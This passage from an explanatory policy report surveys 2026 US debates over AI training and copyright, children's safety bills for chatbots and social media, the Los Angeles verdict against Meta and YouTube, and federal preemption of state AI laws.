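Judges in California had ruled more favorably for developers. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic made fair use of authors' books when it trained its chatbot Claude on them. But he found that it had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training, as Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Anthropic faced a December 2025 trial over the piracy, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and settled for $1.5 billion.

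Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books and pays about $3,000 for each, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. Some authors complained that the sum was too small or that the lawyers were getting too much. The judge rejected the first complaint, but awarded the lawyers only about $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested. Several authors and publishers left the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately.

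Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the authors had brought too little evidence of market harm. He thought future plaintiffs might win by arguing "market dilution", the theory that a model trained on novels harms novelists by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of those books copies theirs. Alsup had dismissed the same worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates more competition for authors. Developers won both cases, but the judges disagreed about whether such competition counts as market harm, the fair use factor that matters most to authors' incomes. Publishers have since based lawsuits against Meta and Google on Chhabria's theory.

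The biggest case still undecided is the one the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, in which news publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide it without a trial, and he had not ruled as of 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Shortly before that date, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that supported its position. Those who filed them included library groups, law professors, a composer and Rick Santorum, a former Republican senator who filed jointly with a former Democratic congressman. The list doesn't show how opinion is divided, because OpenAI left out the briefs on the other side.

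The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position between the two. It told the court that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. If Stein agrees, OpenAI could win on training, the question the White House wants courts to resolve, and still owe publishers money.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California seemed open to the company's fair use defense at one hearing. At a later hearing, she called its arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the outputs at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*). A judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend their complaint (Law360's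 *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

As of early November 2026, no appeals court had decided whether training a chatbot on copyrighted work is fair use. Trial judges had mostly accepted that such training is highly transformative, but had not agreed on what counts as market harm. Piracy remained a serious liability whether or not the training was fair use.

### The Justice Department takes a side

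The White House had asked Congress not to influence the courts, but it had not promised to refrain from doing so itself. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the OpenAI case, urging Judge Stein to find that training is fair use. The government can file such a statement in a case to which it is not a party, and the judge is free to ignore it.

Justice Department lawyers called AI training highly transformative and Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed". According to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026), they also argued that mandatory fees would give the largest companies an "oligopoly", because only they could afford to license everything, and would act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media". They treated outputs separately and allowed that these might still infringe.

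This fits the framework's stated view of training, but it makes the section on licensing look rather half-hearted. In March the administration had suggested that Congress help publishers negotiate payment. By September it was telling a judge that requiring paid licenses would hurt competition and put American companies at a disadvantage. These positions are compatible, since the administration could support voluntary licensing while opposing a requirement. But publishers who had taken the March proposal as a sign of support had reason to reconsider.

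The administration does not seem to have settled its position internally either. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The Copyright Office had supported the dilution theory in a 2025 report, and Trump moved to fire its director, Shira Perlmutter, that year. Department lawyers wrote that her view did not "warrant deference".

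### Two Republican alternatives

Blackburn's discussion draft of 18 March is 291 pages long and, like the framework, is meant to replace a patchwork of state laws with what she calls "one federal rulebook for AI". In *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026), Proskauer expected that a bill based on the framework would look something like hers. The draft and the framework do share an overall direction, including protections for minors and against digital replicas, but they differ in three important parts.

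Blackburn would amend the Copyright Act to say that copying or computationally processing works for AI training without permission is not fair use. Alston & Bird describes this as a "per se" rule, meaning judges would not weigh the four fair use factors. The White House, by contrast, wants judges to decide whether such training is fair use.

The White House wants to stop states from penalizing developers for what other people do with their models. Blackburn would put a duty of care on developers, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Proskauer, her draft would also give private parties a limited right to sue and leave states free to regulate AI in some areas.

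She would also repeal Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so someone defamed on Facebook can generally sue the person who wrote the post but not Facebook. The repeal would affect any site that hosts users' posts, not just AI companies. Proskauer points out that the White House was meanwhile proposing a shield with a similar purpose for AI developers, which would protect them from liability when other people misuse their products. So two Republican plans published in the same week would have moved liability law in opposite directions.

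Hawley introduced a narrower bill, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in July 2025. It would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted works to train AI without their express prior consent. The bill would create a separate federal claim and leave the fair use rule unchanged, so a developer could win on fair use and still lose under Hawley's bill. It also covers personal information that copyright does not protect, such as browsing history.

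Both senators sit on the Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright in the Senate. In the House, copyright bills go through a committee chaired by Jim Jordan of Ohio, who was among the Republicans who endorsed the framework on the day it came out, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). Axios was therefore right that Republicans were divided on copyright. It is harder to say how many others agreed with Blackburn and Hawley, because the full Senate had not voted on either bill by the time of the summit.

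### Should Congress wait for the courts?

The main reason to wait is that the facts vary so much from case to case. ROSS copied a competitor's summaries to build a replacement for them, while Anthropic used novels to build a general-purpose assistant. A law declaring all training fair would have excused ROSS, and Blackburn's rule would treat both companies alike. Judges can also consider evidence of market harm as it accumulates, whereas Congress would have to guess now and might not revisit the law for decades.

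Creators reply that waiting has already taken years and is not neutral. Thomson Reuters sued the start-up ROSS in 2020 and won its appeal in 2026. ROSS had shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, so the delay hurt it too. The Times had been waiting nearly three years for a decision on fair use. Settlements make the wait longer because a case that settles never reaches an appeals court, which is why Alsup's influential ruling remains the opinion of one trial judge. Developers keep training in the meantime, but at their own risk. Anthropic faced potential damages large enough to threaten the company.

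The Copyright Alliance (2026), a trade group, sets out the creators' legal case in a brief in the OpenAI litigation. It argues that training does not serve a transformative purpose and that licensing markets for AI training already exist, so unpaid copying does measurable harm. It also argues that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation undermines the older cases developers rely on. In that decision, the Court held that a magazine's use of Warhol's portrait of Prince served much the same purpose as the photograph he had based it on. The group also wants courts to count the knowing use of pirated copies heavily against fair use.

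Sag thinks the licensing argument fails because of the scale involved. Organizations such as ASCAP can manage millions of rights, he writes, but the most capable models need text from billions of sources, and the widely reported deals cover a tiny fraction of that text. Sag is not neutral, since his was one of the 20 briefs OpenAI quoted, but the practical problem is real because nobody can contact the owner of every web page.

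The Anthropic settlement suggests that the problem is smaller for books. Its administrators identified more than 482,000 titles, and owners came forward for about nine in ten. Books have publishers and registered copyrights, which most web pages lack, so requiring AI companies to license books is much more practical than requiring them to license the internet. Blackburn's rule does not distinguish between the two, as far as law firms' summaries show.

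The possibility of collective licensing weakens the Justice Department's argument about competition. A start-up could not afford to negotiate with thousands of publishers, but it might afford a standard license from a collective, perhaps at a fee tied to its revenue. The White House had suggested this arrangement in March, but the department declined to say whether a licensing system would be feasible. Vivek Shah, who runs the publisher Ziff Davis, called the government's argument muddled for that reason, according to Fischer and Flynn. His criticism is fair, though his company is suing OpenAI.

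### One novel under three sets of rules

Suppose a novelist owns the copyright in her novel and registered it when the book came out. A developer then copies the whole book into its training data without asking her.

Under the framework, she is in the same position as if Congress had done nothing. She can sue in federal court for copyright infringement and ask for damages of $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The developer will plead fair use, and a judge will weigh the four factors. If the developer bought the book, Alsup's reasoning suggests she will get nothing. If it used a pirated copy, the Anthropic settlement suggests she will get around $3,000, less legal fees and whatever she owes her publisher. Her chances also depend on where she sues and whether the judge accepts the dilution theory. She probably could not afford to bring the case alone.

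Under Blackburn's draft, she brings the same kind of lawsuit, but the developer can no longer plead fair use. She still has to prove that it copied her book, which may be difficult if its training data is secret. The judge mostly decides whether she has proved copying and how much she is owed in damages. Few developers would want a case to get that far, so they would either ask her for a license beforehand or leave her book out of their training data. She could ask any price for the license, but a developer could refuse to pay it because it would have a million other novels to choose from.

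A licensing collective would spare her the lawsuit. If it represented 500,000 books and persuaded a developer to pay $50 million a year, an even split would come to $100 per book each year before costs. The collective and the developer would set the price, and she would have little say beyond choosing whether to join. But the framework would not require the developer to negotiate, and a company confident of winning on fair use might offer $5 million or nothing.

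She would do best if both Republican proposals became law. Blackburn's rule would give the developer a reason to pay, and the antitrust exemption would let authors bargain as a group without risking a price-fixing suit. The White House ruled out that combination when it asked Congress not to address whether licenses are required.

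## Why do Republicans disagree about protecting children from AI?

Republicans in Congress mostly agree that children need more protection online, but they disagree about how much of the responsibility technology companies should carry. Hawley and Blackburn want companies to be legally liable for harm their products do to minors, and Hawley also wants to bar minors from using AI companions. House Republican leaders and the White House lean toward lighter rules that would require companies to disclose more, check ages and give parents better controls.

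The disagreement is sharpest over social media, where it has held up a bill that most senators support. Senate committees have unanimously approved both a ban on AI companions for minors and a bill on parental controls for chatbots, so Republican senators have not yet had to choose between the two.

### Liability and lighter rules

A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm without listing the features they must change. Each company would have to work out what might hurt young users, and a regulator or court could later decide that it had done too little. Such a rule can cover products nobody had thought of when Congress wrote it, but a company can never be sure in advance that it has complied.

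Private lawsuits leave enforcement to families. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin have a bill that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill. On 16 November the two senators introduced another bill that would stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration. Hawley accuses the gaming platform Roblox of doing this to abused children. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration does not reflect its safety record.

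A ban is stricter than a duty of care, but it is also clearer. Under a ban, a company would know that it may not offer an AI companion to a 15-year-old, though it would have to find out how old its users are.

Lighter rules require companies to build certain features or disclose certain information. A company might have to let parents limit their child's screen time, for example, or state that its chatbot is not human. After that, it has largely met its obligations, even if a child is later harmed. Parental controls also depend on parents having the time and knowledge to use them.

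In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for lighter rules on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and thinks bans would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose also opposes age verification, which the White House partly supports, so advocates of lighter rules disagree on some points too.

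### What the framework asks for

Most of the framework's provisions on children favor the Republicans who want lighter rules. The White House wants parents to have tools to manage privacy settings, screen time, accounts and the content their children see. It also wants age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking whether a user is a minor, on AI services that minors are likely to use. It says the checks should be "commercially reasonable" and protect privacy. Its only example is parental attestation, in which a parent vouches for the child's age. This is one of the mildest checks, and a child can get around it by posing as a parent.

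The White House also asks Congress to affirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI, including limits on targeted advertising and on collecting children's data to train models. This would mostly confirm current law, so neither side gains much.

Advocates of liability get more from the White House's request that Congress require AI services likely to be used by minors to have features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House does not say whether Congress should list the required features, which would be a fairly light rule, or judge companies by whether their features work, which would come close to a duty of care.

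The White House framework is clearer about what Congress should avoid than about what it should do. It opposes "ambiguous standards about permissible content" and "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. This position favors Republicans who want lighter regulation, since companies have long complained that "reasonable care" is vague and that private lawsuits are unpredictable. It also conflicts with Blackburn's AI draft, which includes a duty of care for developers and a limited right to sue.

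The warning less clearly rules out the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the main Senate bill. KOSA's duty applies to the design of a platform's features, and the version the Senate passed in 2024 had the Federal Trade Commission enforce that duty and gave parents no right to sue. Hawley's ban on AI companions may fit the framework better than its severity suggests, because its main rule is fairly definite.

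The administration accepts some penalties. It tells Congress to build on the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The framework would also let states keep enforcing their general child protection laws, which helps Republicans who favor liability because families usually sue under state law.

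### The main bills

The four bills below cover most of the options.

| Bill | Lead sponsors or negotiators | Main mechanism | Main vote in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act (Senate) | Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) | Duty of care in designing platforms; protective default settings | Commerce Committee, voice vote, 5 August |
| KIDS Act (House) | Guthrie (R), Pallone (D) | Policies to address specified harms; chatbot disclosure; age checks for pornography sites | Full House, 267–117, 29 June |
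| GUARD Act (Senate) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Ban on AI companions for minors; criminal penalties | Judiciary Committee, 22–0, 30 April |
| CHATBOT Act (Senate) | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Family accounts; parental consent; protective default settings | Commerce Committee, voice vote, 5 August |

KOSA has the longest history. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. The current bill has 75 cosponsors. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz listed social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming among the services it covers, but discussed chatbots only under separate bills. So the bill that most divides Republicans on children's safety may do fairly little about AI.

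The House committee approved its own package on party lines on 5 March (Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman, then negotiated a new version with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. House leaders changed or removed the most polarizing parts to win support from both parties, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*. The bill combines 14 proposals, including a version of KOSA without the duty of care (Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*, 2026). The House passed it under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Kids' safety package wins House approval*, 2026).

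After the House passed the KIDS Act, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that key senators gave the bill little chance in its current form.

Hawley's GUARD Act is the toughest of the four. It would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require chatbots to disclose that they are not licensed professionals. A company could face criminal charges if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors and the company knew or recklessly disregarded it, according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*. Britt, an Alabama Republican, is one of the bill's lead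 sponsors. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley said the committee vote had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry".

Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act two days before that vote. Children could use chatbots only through family accounts that their parents oversee, and teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and tell the parents if there is a family account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026).

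Cruz would put parents in charge of their children's chatbot use, whereas Hawley would ban AI companions for minors even if their parents approved. This difference has not yet led to a fight. The Judiciary Committee, on which Cruz sits, approved Hawley's ban unanimously, and Cruz's own bill passed the Commerce Committee without recorded opposition. Congress could pass both bills, which would ban companions for minors and let parents supervise their children's use of other chatbots.

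Much would then depend on the definition of a companion. Many people use general-purpose chatbots for company as well as for homework. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A narrow federal definition could also exempt such products.

### The dispute over the duty of care

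The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) compares the similar-sounding House and Senate versions of KOSA. The Senate bill would require platforms to use "reasonable care" in designing and introducing features to avoid exposing minors to certain harms. The House bill would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address specified harms.

Suppose a video app plays one clip after another and keeps a 13-year-old up until three in the morning. Under the Senate bill, a regulator could argue that the company should never have given a child endless autoplay. Under the House bill, the company could point to its written policy on compulsive use and show that it had complied. A regulator might answer that the policy was unreasonable, which could still lead to arguments about design, but the company would start in a stronger position than under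 the Senate bill.

The House bill is tougher than its critics suggest. The Federal Trade Commission could seek civil penalties, and state attorneys general could seek damages on behalf of their residents. Many of its rules, including those on chatbots, would apply if a company "should have known" that a user was a minor, so a company that ignored obvious signs that a user was a child would risk liability. House members declined to create a new duty in federal law, but their bill would preserve the state tort and product liability law under which families already sue.

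Some Republicans oppose the duty of care because they fear censorship. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky accepted in 2024 that KOSA was meant to protect children, but he called the bill a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences", according to the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024). He objected that it would make platforms responsible for mitigating harms such as anxiety. News about wars can make teenagers anxious, and a platform worried about penalties might hide it. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute called KOSA "a dangerous assault on free speech", Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.

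This worry is reasonable, but the bill's focus on design partly answers it. A platform can turn off autoplay or late-night notifications for children without removing any posts. Recommendation algorithms are a harder case, because changing what they promote changes what users read. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) lists algorithmic recommendations and endless scroll among the features the duty would cover.

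Republicans divide only roughly into a strict Senate and a lenient House. Those who oppose KOSA do not always prefer lighter rules. Mike Lee of Utah was one of the three senators who voted against it in 2024, but he cosponsors Hawley's companion ban (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025)). In the House, Erin Houchin of Indiana wants to ban social media accounts for children under 16, which goes further than KOSA. The Energy and Commerce Committee replaced the ban in an earlier bill of hers with a requirement that platforms get parental consent before processing the data of users under 16.

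Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent just before the October recess. Any senator can block such a request, and Paul did. According to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), members in each chamber treated the duty of care as non-negotiable. None of the four bills had become law by mid-November 2026.

### Speech and privacy objections to age checks

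Rules for minors only work if a company knows which users are minors. To be fairly sure, it may have to check everyone, so adults would also need to show identification, submit to a facial age estimate or give up the service. The company or its contractor may then hold sensitive data that thieves could steal. Users also lose some anonymity, which matters to a teenager who asks a chatbot about abuse at home.

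The First Amendment objection to age checks is that they keep people from lawful speech. Adults have a right to read and share such speech online, and minors have speech rights too. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have recognized burdens on both groups' speech. But in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires certain pornography sites to verify users' ages. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Outside pornography cases, some courts have applied strict scrutiny, a tougher test, and struck down limits on minors' access to platforms.

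Cruz cited the Texas ruling in support of the SCREEN Act, which would require age checks for pornography sites nationwide. The ruling supports that bill well, but it is a weaker precedent for chatbots, which produce much speech that minors have a right to receive. The Commerce Committee's vote on pornography split 15 to 13 by party, with Republicans united. The committee has to vote again because too few members attended in person.

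KOSA states that it does not require age verification. Critics reply that a company can't safely ignore users' ages if it may be liable for harm to minors. The House bill's "should have known" standard creates a similar incentive to check ages. Companies could reduce the need for checks by giving everyone the most protective settings, but adults might not like those settings.

The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups have different concerns about Hawley's bill, the GUARD Act, and consider its language overly broad. The bill's full name includes "User Age-verification", and a ban could hardly work without checking users' ages. Parental attestation would not help much, since Hawley does not want parents to be able to consent.

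The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that KOSA would encourage censorship that particularly hurts LGBTQ+ and disabled young people, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. At the August committee meeting, Blackburn answered general criticism of the bill by saying that if companies claim "we can't do it", then "quite honestly, we don't believe you". That may be a good answer to companies that plead technical difficulty, but it doesn't address the censorship objection, because a company might find it easy to remove lawful posts.

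### The Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley G.M. or K.G.M., testified that she became hooked on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. By 13 she had developed depression, self-harm, social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder, an obsession with perceived flaws in one's appearance. Madhyamam's *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user* also describes the strain on her family and school life. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026).

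Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed their products to keep people watching for as long as possible, because more viewing brings in more advertising money. They focused on design because Section 230 would probably have defeated a claim over the harmful videos she had seen. The lawyers compared the business to the tobacco industry, according to MLex, a legal news service.

After a six-week trial and nine days of deliberation, the jury found on 25 March 2026 that both companies had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers. It also found that the designs were a substantial factor in her harm. The jurors split 10 to 2, which is enough for a verdict in a California civil case. They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%.

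The jury also found that the companies acted with malice, which allowed it to consider punitive damages (KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026)). Punitive damages doubled the total to $6 million. Meta owes $4.2 million and Google, which owns YouTube, owes $1.8 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*.

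Those sums are trivial for either company, but the case matters more as a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what similar cases are worth. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, reported that it could influence thousands of other lawsuits. A thousand awards of the same size would cost $6 billion. But other juries don't have to follow this one, and other plaintiffs may have weaker evidence of what caused their illnesses.

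Meta and Google asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused on 9 June. The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected their Section 230 defense because the law does not address companies' design choices and because she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that Google had already said it would appeal, arguing that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

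The distinction between design and content is the most vulnerable part of the verdict. An endless feed would hook nobody if it had no content, so design does its harm partly through content. An appeals court could decide that the two cannot be cleanly separated.

The New Mexico verdict that Hawley mentioned at the summit came from a different kind of case, a consumer protection suit that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in 2023. His investigators posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how the company responded. The jury awarded $375 million.

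### What a social media verdict means for chatbots

Hawley has treated social media and chatbots as the same problem. When the Judiciary Committee approved his chatbot bill, the GUARD Act, he repeated his summit remark about profit and children's lives almost word for word, according to The Fulcrum, a news site. eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* also describes the bill as applying the logic of the verdicts to a more intimate technology.

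The comparison works best for features that keep children coming back. The CHATBOT Act would let parents turn off push notifications and rewards and limit the time their children spend with a chatbot. A jury could assess those features much as the Los Angeles jury assessed Instagram's. Long-term memory may be another such feature, since a chatbot that remembers a child's secrets is harder to leave. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which the Commerce Committee approved on the same day, would restrict how long companies can keep those memories. Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period because memory helps with tasks such as learning a language.

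The comparison is weaker for what chatbots write. Kuhl told her jury to ignore content, but many parents who blame chatbots object to what the chatbot said. They allege that it encouraged self-harm or talked to their child about sex, and a verdict about autoplay and notifications is little help in judging such claims.

Section 230 may also give chatbot developers less protection than social media companies, because a chatbot generates its own replies instead of hosting other people's posts. That could make chatbot cases easier to win. Developers can still argue that the First Amendment protects the output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept this argument at an early stage of a mother's suit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company.

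Republicans can draw opposite lessons from the verdict. Kaley G.M. won without a new federal law, which suggests that state law already lets families hold companies liable. But she had to wait until she was 20, and her lawyers had to work around Section 230. A federal duty of care would, in principle, let a regulator act earlier. Because the jury considered the harm to only one person, the verdict doesn't settle whether Congress should ban a product for every minor.

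### How many minors use chatbots, and does it harm them?

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used AI chatbots, with about three in ten using them every day. Earlier that year, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers about AI companions and found that 72% had tried one and about half used one regularly. About a third of users said a companion had said or done something that made them uncomfortable.

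More teenagers reported trying a companion than using any chatbot, which is odd because companions are only one kind of chatbot. Common Sense counted people who had tried a companion only once and allowed for general-purpose chatbots used as companions, which may explain some of the gap. Both surveys rely on teenagers' own reports, and they are better evidence that chatbot use is common than of how many teenagers treat a chatbot as a friend.

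The best-known evidence of serious harm comes from individual cases. McQue describes a girl in Colorado who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including one over the suicide of a Florida teenager, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. Because the companies settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

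Such cases can reveal serious failures, especially if the family has a record of the conversations, but they cannot show how often chatbots harm minors or what would have happened without the chatbots. A survey showing that heavy users are more depressed would not prove that chatbots cause depression, since lonely or depressed teenagers may turn to them for comfort. Researchers could learn more by following a large group of teenagers from before they start using chatbots, or by randomly assigning some to use them less.

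Congress needs less evidence for some of these proposals than for others. A few well-documented failures are enough to justify requiring chatbots to refer suicidal children to a crisis line, because the requirement would impose little burden and rarely hurt anyone. A ban on AI companions for minors would affect every minor, including those who find them helpful or harmless, so supporters need some idea of how common the harm is and what children would lose.

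## Which state AI laws should a federal law override?

At the Axios summit Kratsios, Cammack and Hawley all accepted that a national AI law would displace some state laws, but Republicans have had much more trouble agreeing on which ones. The White House wants states to stop regulating how companies develop AI. The main House bill started out almost as broad. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding every state law aimed at AI development for three years. In July they limited the override to rules about catastrophic risk. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones.

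The case for overriding a state law is strongest when Congress replaces it with a similar national rule. The House bill meets that test better than the framework does, but it also has gaps.

### What the framework would displace and keep

The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". A federal law that barred states from regulating it would most clearly override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which apply to the companies that build the most capable models.

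The framework's other two limits concern what people do with AI. A state could not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that is legal to do without it. For example, employers may legally sort job applications by hand, so the federal law might override a state law requiring them to audit hiring software for bias. A state also could not penalize a developer because a fraudster or stalker misused its model.

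States would keep laws of general applicability, which apply to everyone and not just to AI companies. A prosecutor could still charge a chatbot company with deceiving its customers, under the same statute that covers car dealers. Counties could still use zoning to reject a data center.

States could also still decide which AI systems their own police forces and schools use. A large state such as California could use this exception to influence developers, by refusing to buy from those that did not publish their safety tests. Companies that wanted the contract would have to comply, even if the state could not impose the same requirement by law.

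### The words courts would have to interpret

If Congress copied the framework's wording into law, judges would have a lot to decide. "Undue burdens" is probably the vaguest phrase, and the Supreme Court has struggled with the interstate commerce test behind it. In 2023 the Court considered a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if the farm is in another state. Pork producers argued that nearly all the cost fell on other states. They lost, but the justices could not agree on whether a judge can weigh a cost in dollars against a moral benefit to Californians. A judge comparing the cost of a safety audit with a small chance of disaster would face much the same problem.

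The exception for general laws is ambiguous about children, where many Republicans most want states to keep their powers. The White House would spare laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers". A state defending a law on chatbots for minors would argue that "particular laws" covers it. A developer would reply that a law written for chatbots is not generally applicable, and that "including" only introduces examples of general laws. The framework's section on children supports the developer's reading, because it also spares only "generally applicable" laws.

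"AI development" has no clear boundary either. Suppose a state bans chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors. The law is about how children use the product, but the developer may have to retrain its model to comply. A court could treat the law as regulating use, development or both.

Two of the framework's instructions also conflict. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan an attack, and his victims sue the developer for negligence. Negligence law applies to everyone, so the exception for general laws would let the case go ahead. But the developer would argue that damages penalize it for a third party's crime, and the framework would forbid such penalties. The White House does not explain which instruction takes precedence.

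### How the exceptions changed after the December order

The framework protects a state's own use of AI as well as the exceptions in Trump's December 2025 order do, but it is narrower on child safety and data centers.

The order's exception for laws protecting children applied whether or not a law was generally applicable. It would easily have covered a state law on AI companions, but it is doubtful that such a law would survive under the framework. The order also exempted state laws on data center infrastructure in general, apart from permitting reforms, while the framework mentions only zoning and the placement of facilities. A state law that makes data centers pay for new power lines is not a zoning law, so the order's wording covered it more clearly. The law may be safe under the framework anyway, because it is hard to describe as an AI law.

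The framework would also let states keep their fraud and consumer protection laws, which the order did not list. This benefits the states because their attorneys general often use such laws against technology companies.

The order's exceptions limited only what the advisers could recommend to Congress, so the Justice Department's litigation task force could still challenge a state child safety law.

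### The Republican case for one national rule

Cammack worried that fifty sets of rules would hurt start-ups. Obernolte wants to give developers "clear rules of the road", according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Complying with many different laws is expensive, but state frontier laws are a poor example of the problem. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. California's AB 2013 is a better example because it requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and has no exemption for small companies.

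The argument from interstate commerce is stronger. A developer usually trains one model and sells it nationwide. It cannot easily train a separate version for each state, so the strictest state can set the rule for the whole country, even though people elsewhere have no vote there. This is a good reason for national rules on training and testing, but a weaker reason to override laws on how people use AI, since a company can often turn off a feature in one state and leave it on in another.

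Republicans, including Trump in November 2025, also argue that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The framework would have Congress preempt state laws that "act contrary to" the national strategy for "global AI dominance". But a federal audit takes a developer as much time as an identical state audit, so a concern about speed supports light rules more than uniform ones. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, who cosponsors the House bill, said by contrast that innovation and guardrails "are necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

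### The Republican case for state authority

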